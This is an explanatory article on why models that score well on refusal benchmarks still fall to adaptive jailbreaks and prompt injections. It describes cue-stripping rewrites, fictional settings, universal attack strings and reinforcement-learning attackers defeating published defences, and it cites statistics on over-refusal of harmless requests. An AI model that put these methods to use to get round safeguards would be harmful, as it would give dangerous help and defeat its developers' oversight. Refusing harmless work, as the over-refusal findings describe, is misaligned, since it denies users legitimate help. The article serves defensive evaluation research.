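# Refusal benchmarks and adaptive red-teaming: why AI models that pass refusal tests still fail determined attackers

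## What a refusal test measures and what an adaptive attack changes

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions for a weapon or code for breaking into someone else's computer. Two kinds of test check how well this training works. A refusal benchmark sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to get a harmful answer by any method they can find. Red teams have obtained harmful answers, sometimes within hours, from models that decline nearly every request on a benchmark. A model can pass one test and fail the other because the two measure different things.

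Refusal is also only one of several safeguards, which are any measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly defines safeguards as technical measures developers use to stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

A refusal benchmark is a list of requests that a model should decline. A script sends each request to the model, usually once, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The judge is sometimes a person but usually another language model. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declined. When the requests are wrapped in an attack, researchers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can ramble without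 refusing or helping.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the attack success rate for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula is a plain average, and it inherits every choice that went into its parts. Under older judges that merely searched replies for set phrases, Mazeika and colleagues could shift the result by up to 30% just by changing the length at which they cut the replies off. The unit matters too. If an attacker tries ten times to get one answer and succeeds once, the success rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per harmful goal.

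A list of harmful requests also cannot measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless or legitimate requests. A model that refused every request would score 100%. The hard cases are dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Mazeika and colleagues filtered these out of their list because developers would be unlikely to block them.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT

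The best-known lists of harmful requests were first made to measure attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an automated jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives a model to get past its safeguards. This one was a computed string of text that a user appends to a request. To measure how well it worked, they needed requests that models refuse, so they made AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings for the attack to make the model produce word for word and 500 harmful instructions for it to make the model follow. They noted that most safety-trained models will not comply with these when asked directly.

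The models refused most of the plain requests before the attack. On 388 of the instructions, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 47.4% of those with one appended string. Its rate was 86.6% when a request counted as successful if any of several strings worked. By that more generous count, GPT-4 reached 46.9%, up from 8.0% on plain requests, and Claude 2 reached only 2.1%, up from 0%.

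HarmBench followed in February 2024 with a wider purpose, to compare many attacks and defences under one procedure. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier papers. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, across seven areas that include cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. A hundred of the text items add a passage of context, which makes answers hard to find with a search engine. When one of the researchers searched for ten minutes on each of 20 sampled items, they found answers to half of those from AdvBench and none of those with added context. A fine-tuned language model judges the replies and counts an attack as successful if the tested model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote does not run.

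HarmBench tested 33 models against 18 attack methods. No model withstood every attack, and no attack broke every model. The paper also describes a small model trained against only the attack from Zou and colleagues. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 30.2% against the next most robust one. The gain was smaller against different kinds of attack. This is mild overfitting, in which improvement on a test's prompts or attacks does not fully carry over to others. Testers usually guard against it with held-out material, which they keep from the developer so that it cannot influence training or tuning. HarmBench reserves 410 of its behaviours for testing and forbids tuning on them, but the whole list is public, so the rule depends on good faith.

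Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a different complaint, that inventors of jailbreaks exaggerated their success. Part of the trouble lay in the prompts. AdvBench, which they count at 520 prompts, contained 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories, and its makers kept only prompts that the latest models of the major providers refused. Its judge also asks more of a reply:

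score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge rates the other two terms from 1 to 5, which are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 5 for convincingness and 3 for detail scores 0.75. An incoherent reply scores 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues warn that 313 prompts are too few to measure a model's robustness on their own.

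Researchers have used these lists far more widely than their makers planned. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, count over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. The *StrongREJECT* version in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library lets the tester modify each prompt with a jailbreak, but HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, sends HarmBench's 400 text items to models without any of the attack methods. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, which analyses those results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top.

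Bunching is what one should expect. Sent plain, AdvBench and StrongREJECT largely re-measure the condition on which their makers chose the prompts, and HarmBench loses the part that made it difficult. (The wording of the prompts makes refusal easier still, a problem with a literature of its own.)

Newer benchmarks fix some of this. The AILuminate safety benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons keeps half of them private so that developers cannot train on the official test. A system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violations. Each test is still a single message and reply, but MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark that measures how far a system's score falls under jailbreaks.

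### Fixed prompts and attackers who adjust

A static test fixes its prompts before anyone tries them on the model. HarmBench is static when its prompts are sent without an added attack, and so is a library of old jailbreaks replayed against a new model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes such replays as common practice in papers that propose defences. Those jailbreaks worked on some earlier model, and the new model's developer can read the same library.

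An adaptive attack changes in response to the model's answers or to what the attacker knows about its safeguards. In a small early example from the AdvBench paper, some requests still failed on GPT-3.5 after the automated attack. One of the researchers reworded these by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them past the same unchanged model.

The number of messages in a test is separate from whether the test is static or adaptive. A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply, while a multi-turn test is a conversation. A multi-turn test can be static if someone wrote the user's side in advance, and an adaptive attacker can work in single turns by opening a new conversation for every try. A conversation does give the attacker more options. In the jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model family from July 2026,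 simulated attackers probe, adapt and escalate from message to message. OpenAI reports the worst-case success of the defence as the attack budget (the attempts, hours or money an attacker may use) grows.

Some studies cover both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which should be distinguished. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party who plants text in an email or web page that the model will read. Nasr and colleagues list stealing private data and sending unauthorised messages as typical aims. Refusal training helps little against these attacks because a model would not ordinarily refuse an instruction such as forwarding an email. The success rate of injections is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles weapons questions, even when the same defence is meant to stop both kinds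 of attack.

### The layers between a user and a harmful answer

Mazeika and colleagues divide defences into those that change the model and those that operate outside it. Refusal training changes the model. Defences outside the model may include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. A company may also monitor each account's activity over time.

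GPT-5.6 has all of these. OpenAI trained the models to decline dangerous requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A classifier can monitor the internal activity of either of the two larger models as it writes an answer, and pause the output until a second check determines whether the content is harmful. Another classifier scans conversations for the sensitive subjects and passes what it flags to a reasoning model, which blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that cross a risk threshold. Vetted researchers can apply for looser settings, so the product's safeguards vary by user.

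OpenAI ran its content benchmarks and the conversational jailbreak test on the models without the outer layers. A separate experiment shows how much those layers can matter. OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse them. It then applied the best one to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attacked model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the attack, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them in response.

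This attack would have looked devastating in a test of the bare model and harmless in a test of the final product. But the zero comes from a static test, which replayed one known attack against safeguards that the attack's discovery had helped to improve. The UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged access, including real-time feedback from the classifiers, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

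Disagreement between the layers can mislead in other ways. In 2023 Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a filter in Claude's chat interface that was absent from the interface for programmers, so Claude's measured strength depended on which interface was tested. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models against its own o3 and o4-mini, the jailbreak tests focused on trained-in safeguards, so the resulting ranking may not hold for the products. Account monitoring is even harder to test because it works on patterns of behaviour, and a script that scores 400 separate replies doesn't measure its effect.

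### The average prompt and the best attack

A refusal rate is an average over prompts that somebody chose. An attacker with a given harmful goal needs only one input that works, out of all those the attack budget allows, so security depends on the best attack they can find. In the notation above, the maximum of c(f(x), y) over those inputs matters much more than its average over a list.

A hypothetical model declines 99 of 100 benchmark prompts. It answers the remaining one because the prompt is in an unusual format, and it would answer the other 99 in that format too. The model scores 99% on the benchmark, but a user who spots the pattern can rewrite the refused requests and get answers to all 100.

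A second, hypothetical model declines only 90 of the 100 prompts, and each of its ten failures is a quirk of a single request. It has ten times as many failures as the first model, but an attacker who knows all ten quirks gets only ten answers and no help with any other request. For anyone worried about attackers, the benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order. If none of the prompts had used the unusual format, the first model would have scored 100%.

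Such reusable weaknesses exist. Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful instructions to compute a single attack string against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta. The same string then worked on 84 of 100 instructions that they had not used in the search.

In the StrongREJECT experiments, Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o. Most averaged below 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the strongest averaged 0.74. Taking the best jailbreak for each prompt gave 0.95. That figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the judge's errors inflate the highest of 37 noisy scores, and a real attacker would have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. Still, an attacker free to choose among the methods would have got useful answers to nearly every prompt.

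Averages are the right kind of measure for accidents and casual misuse. To estimate how often ordinary users will see bad output, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, again answer the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations, and predicted that about 8.6 turns in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. A benchmark's refusal rate is also an average, but over a list of prompts that resembles neither everyday traffic nor the efforts of a determined attacker.

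Nobody can measure the worst case directly, because a red team that fails to break in has shown only that its own people, methods and budget were not enough. How large the budget should be is disputed. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not credit a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary processors running for a day. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. By the stricter standard of Nasr and colleagues, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence is not robust. By OpenAI's standard, the result of a red-team exercise is how difficult the break-in was, so a report that leaves out the attackers' hours, access and skill omits most of the finding.

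## Refusal tests whose wording reveals the harmful intent

Benchmark prompts usually reveal harmful intent, often in the verb, but someone planning a fraud has little reason to tell a chatbot that it is a fraud. A model can therefore earn a high refusal rate by reacting to words associated with wrongdoing, and its score doesn't measure whether it would refuse the same request in more neutral words.

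Golchin and Wetter made this complaint about AdvBench and HarmBench in February 2026. They call wording that gives away the intent "triggering cues". Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad in almost any context, while others, such as "without getting caught", sound bad because of the request around them. They listed the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and word triples in the two benchmarks combined, and found many cues of both kinds.

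They also claim that real attackers, even unskilled ones, rarely write like this. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from the security literature, not a sample of real misuse. Some people do ask openly, and blunt benchmark prompts are a fair test of how a model responds to them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sorted about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic by intent and reported separate results for requests with a stated or strongly implied harmful purpose.

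### Near-copies in the benchmarks

Heavy use of the same cues also makes prompts resemble one another. To measure this, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then scored the similarity of each pair of lists, with 1 as a perfect match, and counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to any other prompt in the same benchmark reached a chosen threshold.

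At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and over 11% still were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size.

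The AdvBench figure at a similarity threshold of 0.85 probably overstates the problem. Many of the prompts open with the same words, which raises their similarity scores even when the requests differ. Golchin and Wetter chose their similarity model to limit this effect, but that choice is very unlikely to have eliminated it. Shared openings are a less plausible explanation for the figure at 0.95, or for the repeated bomb-making requests that Souly and colleagues had found.

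Duplicates make a benchmark smaller than it looks. If a model fails none of n independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, that is 0.6%. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, and had only 207 left. That raises the bound to 1.4%.

But duplication does not explain the high refusal rates. On the reduced list of unique prompts, the ten models in the main experiment still gave harmful answers to only 3.86% of prompts on average.

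### The same requests without the cues

For that experiment, Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite every prompt to remove the cues, instructing it to keep the harmful purpose and all relevant details. They sent the old and new versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used the 200 standard HarmBench items, which come without a passage of context. They also used StrongREJECT, which they had not used when designing the rewriting, after dropping the prompts it shares with AdvBench.

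The table gives the mean attack success rate over the ten models, per harmful goal.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Original wording | One rewritten version | Several rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (up to 3) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (up to 5) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (up to 4) |

The last column shows results for an adaptive attack, in which the rewriting model received the versions that had failed and wrote new ones. By the final round, the attack had a success rate of at least 90% against every model on every benchmark.

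On HarmBench, at least, a low attack success rate on the original prompts did not mean a model would resist the rewritten ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rates of the ten models on the original prompts, 0.5% each, but the two highest on the rewritten prompts, 89% and 83%. Grok 4 had a much higher rate than either on the original prompts, 36%, but a lower one on the rewritten prompts, 80%.

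The exact figures have changed slightly over time. In *The AI safety illusion*, a February post on his employer's website, Golchin (2026) reported that rewriting raised the mean from about 5% to about 87% on AdvBench and from about 14% to about 80% on HarmBench.

### What the rewriting can and cannot show

The results are valid only if the rewritten prompts still ask for the same harmful thing. Golchin and Wetter checked this through the responses, which were judged by GPT-5.1, the same OpenAI model that had rewritten the prompts. It compared each response with a statement of the original harmful purpose, written by GPT-4o, and was instructed to rate the response as safer if the rewriting had lost that purpose. A response counted as a success only if GPT-5.1 judged it both unsafe and practical. This check is weak because if GPT-5.1 wrongly treated a rewritten prompt as keeping its purpose,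 it may well have made the same mistake when it graded the response.

Three human experts reviewed 100 of the responses. Their majority view matched GPT-5.1's verdict on safety in 90 cases and on practicality in 94. The practicality figure is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because on each benchmark GPT-5.1 called at least 98% of the unsafe answers practical after the first rewriting. A judge that always said "practical" might have agreed with the experts about as often. The experts also found practicality hard to judge, and on average two of them agreed on it only 77% of the time.

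Even so, grading errors of this size are too small to explain the increase in successful attacks. If one in five of the successes on AdvBench were grading errors, the mean success rate would still be about 70%, up from 3.86%.

Usefulness is a more serious doubt. Besides changing words, the rewriting moved requests out of the real world and into invented settings. The judge accepted an answer as practical if a reader could apply it with reasonable adjustments, but this was an opinion formed by reading, and nobody tried to carry out the advice. The two sample answers that Golchin and Wetter describe concern a disinformation campaign and a trade in stolen cars. Advice of that sort is largely about organising people, and most of it survives a change of scenery. Help with a biological or chemical weapon depends much more on exact materials and quantities, which an answer set in an invented world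 may leave vague or get wrong. A mean over a whole benchmark therefore tells us least about the domains in which misuse would be worst. (Whether broken refusals yield usable help is a question that needs experiments of its own.)

The change of setting also makes it harder to tell whether the cues caused the refusals. Putting a request in a fictional setting is a familiar jailbreak, and it might have worked with every cue left in place. Golchin and Wetter changed the vocabulary and the setting together and ran no version with only one of the changes. Their experiment shows that models which refuse the benchmark prompts comply with disguised versions of them, which is a problem for the benchmarks however the disguise works. It gives much weaker support to their claim that refusals are "largely driven" by the cues.

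Both authors work for Labelbox, a data vendor that stands to benefit from a finding that free public datasets are inadequate. That is a good reason to want an independent repetition, but not to dismiss the result, since the paper includes the instructions and settings needed to repeat it. The models tested also now have successors. Several of them ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, which probably gave them less chance to work out what a request was for.

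Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private tests rely on the same cues, because a rewriting method based on public benchmarks worked on every company's models. This is a guess about tests they had not seen, and there is some evidence against it. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, graded models on real ChatGPT prompts, including dual-use ones. Anthropic lists "new, higher-difficulty assessments" among the safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6, though harder tests may still be bluntly worded.

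### Changing one word at a time

A cleaner test changes the vocabulary but not the setting. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran one in *Which Words a Model Fears*, using eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They measured a model's internal activity to identify the word in a harmful prompt that contributed most to a refusal, then replaced that word with a synonym that has no harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

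Conversely, when Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harmful word to prompts that the models had been answering, the refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 points. On harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, replacing one word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

Vocabulary therefore matters even without an invented setting. But its effect here, 8 to 23 points, is far smaller than the 69 to 85 points in the table above. That gap is a reason not to attribute the whole collapse to vocabulary. It doesn't measure how much the invented settings contributed, because one word is rarely the only cue in a prompt and the two studies used different models.

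Other details in the study weaken the strongest version of the cue argument. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no substitute, because every word that kept the meaning also had a harmful association. In those prompts the alarming word is the name of the thing requested, so a model that reacts to it is reacting to the content. Refusals fell, but the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the lost refusals must have been replaced by fairly harmless replies. As in the larger experiment, language models rather than people checked that the meaning was unchanged.

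Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports a contrary result. Kwon sorted existing AdvBench prompts, without rewriting them, by whether they contained words from a predefined list of triggers. A small Qwen model refused 100% of both groups, so its results can't show whether trigger words make refusal more likely. SmolLM2, another small model that refuses less overall, refused 66% of the prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Kwon concludes that refusal tracks a prompt's harmfulness much more than its wording.

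That seems right for these two models and this list of words. But an AdvBench prompt with none of the listed words still makes an openly harmful request. The comparison shows that a model can recognise such a request without particular words, but it doesn't test requests whose wording doesn't reveal a harmful purpose.

For example, Yuan and colleagues sent o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical details. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that was slightly more explicit about what the user wanted to do. A single pair of prompts proves little, but the researchers present it as an illustration of a general weakness in refusal training, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently.

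### Why refusal training generalizes poorly

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023), before any of these experiments. The first is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a wide range of text but its refusals from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand and answer requests in forms that the safety examples never covered. The second is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to decline some of them, and an attacker can phrase a request so that the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse.

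The experiments on wording fit mismatched generalization well, since the safety examples cover blunt requests but not quietly worded ones. Newer work on training helps explain why models learn the wrong boundary for refusals. In ordinary refusal training, a developer shows the model a harmful request paired with a refusal, but nothing in the pair indicates which part of the request was the reason for refusing, so the model can learn to associate the refusal with any part of it.

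Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this on harmless leftovers. They had GPT-4o strip the harm out of training requests and keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that refused almost nothing and trained it to minimise

L = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

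where α sets how much the refusals count. Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the leftovers. With α = 1, which means training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With α = 0.2 it still refused 71.37%. Refusals became rarer as the researchers paraphrased the leftovers further away from the training requests, down to 45.38% for the loosest paraphrases at α = 0.2.

A model can learn a very crude rule for refusing this way. In one run, a model refused 95.75% of the problems in GSM8K, the same school mathematics set that served as a comparison for AdvBench, although its training had included about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. When Xue and colleagues replaced those 22,000 examples with 248 made from the harmless leftovers, the refusal rate dropped to 0.99%. The change also made the model somewhat easier to attack, raising the attack success rate on one list of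 harmful requests from 1.36% to 7.95%.

This evidence concerns over-refusal, so it supports the argument about cues only indirectly. If training teaches a model to refuse in response to words that merely accompany harm, the model should be less likely to refuse a harmful request that lacks those words. Xue and colleagues did not test this prediction.

Yuan and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they changed what the training rewards. They trained two models in the same way except for the safety method. One learned to refuse or comply according to the intent in the request. The other earned a reward of

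r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing under this rule, however innocent the request sounded. The second model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones, which is what one would expect if the older method had taught the first model to rely on how a request sounds. OpenAI did the grading itself, and the prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the comparison does not show how the second model would fare against people trying to break it.

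Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. If the answer opens as a refusal, the rest follows, but if it opens helpfully, the training does little to pull the model back. Later work supports this but suggests that safety training is not the only cause. Kwon found that small models depend heavily on the early part of an answer whether or not they have had safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing on a base model, one that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with the other. Language models tend to continue an answer the way it began, and refusal training has to rely on that tendency.

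The evidence on competing objectives is less direct and comes from models' internal signals. A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to detect the harm, as mismatched generalization would predict, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the second is possible. It found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Strengthening the harmfulness signal on a harmless request made the model judge the request harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation across five model families.

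Both kinds of failure occur. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, which is compatible with competing objectives but does not prove them. Persuasive rewording can sometimes lead a model to judge a harmful request harmless. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal could catch attacks of the first kind, and Zhao and colleagues built one that performed about as well as, or better than, a dedicated safety classifier. It would be much less useful against rewording that removes the signal. Golchin and Wetter saw only the models' answers, so they could not tell which failure they had caused.

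## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who knew them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested twelve of the many published defences that developers can add to a model's ordinary safety training. The papers introducing these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

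The study is stronger evidence about how to test defences than about whether models will refuse weapons questions, because it tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injections planted by a third party.

### Four types of defence, four types of attack

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage tuned by an algorithm against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are training defences, which train the model further on examples of attacks. The filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers.

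The remaining two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON protects agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending an email. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a different one. An action that appears in both runs probably came from planted text.

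All the attacks repeated a loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, and using the most promising attempts to write better ones. Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores. Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts while an algorithm decides which to keep. These searches used up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth method, people write the attacks.

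Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may see everything inside the model, or its outputs and the probabilities behind them, or only the outputs. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they kept to the original paper's test procedure where they could. Because the attacks and test procedures varied, the results can't be used to rank the defences.

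The human attacks came from an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's steps and revise their text, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper.

The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to score well without beating the defence. One attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, but this only exploited language models' tendency to echo repeated text.

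### What happened to the near-zero rates

The table covers the eight defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with both a fixed attack and an adaptive search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive figure is the share of scenarios in which the search found a working injection within 800 queries. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

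| Type of defence | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret | MELON | 0% | 89% |

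Attacks using reinforcement learning defeated the other four defences. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker still redirected the protected model to a different task. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended one.

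Some of the table's figures for fixed attacks are well above zero, which shows how much a low rate depends on the model behind the defence. Spotlighting let through only 1% of the fixed attacks when the researchers combined it with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted 95% of them, but it made almost no difference on Gemini. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time with no defence, so even a useless defence would have had a perfect score.

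GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline result. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence and in 47% to 81% when it had one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not show it.

PIGuard did best of the filters, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the injections would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but without them the study can't show that every known defence against injection fails.

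People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of hundreds of people against a single automated run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

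Success rates per submission were much lower. When MELON protected GPT-5, only 1% to 2% of the participants' submissions worked. Someone who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the defence had held.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers, the programs that label what a picture shows, had already failed in much the same way. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the program mislabels it. Researchers published defences against adversarial examples at leading conferences, and other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who later helped lead the twelve-defence study, and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

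The people who broke those defences assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883. A design can leak or be guessed, and its owner can't replace it as easily as a password. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Most of that success came from trying repeatedly and watching the results, which any patient attacker can do.

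Researchers testing image classifiers had fast algorithms that reliably found a flaw if there was one. No equally dependable method exists for text, where a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. A language model that withstands an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that does the same.

One approach, *adversarial training*, did protect image classifiers, but only against the kinds of alteration used in training. In the version Aleksander Madry and colleagues used in 2018, the developer computes new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks did not work.

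### Learning the attacks in the training set

MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against template attacks, clearly shows the weakness of a fixed collection of attacks because it can be compared with the original model. The extra training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but cut that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The training had overfitted the model to a red team, teaching it to resist attacks like those in its training set but only delaying others.

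In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven of the same twelve defences, using two small open models. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

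Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but could run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. Their results without a defence help separate the effect of this choice from the effect of adaptive attacks. Against undefended Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time and the adaptive ones 32.1%, averaged over five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The PIGuard filter cut the fixed attacks' success rate by about nine-tenths, to 3.3%, but did not reduce that of the adaptive ones, which was 33.8%. MetaSecAlign held up better against the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, and cut the fixed attacks' rate to 3.5%.

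One obvious repair, adding adaptive attacks to the training data, can leave a model more vulnerable to attacks missing from that data. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on examples from an attacking model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The success rate of one family of attacks it wasn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They attribute this to rewarding the attacker only for success. Once something works, nothing rewards the attacker for exploring further, so it keeps producing variants of the same trick. Its examples clustered around two templates, which the defending model learned to recognise.

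The explanation is convincing, but He and colleagues overstate how badly the repair failed. Across the five families of unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the rate for an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Narrow training helped overall but made the model more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

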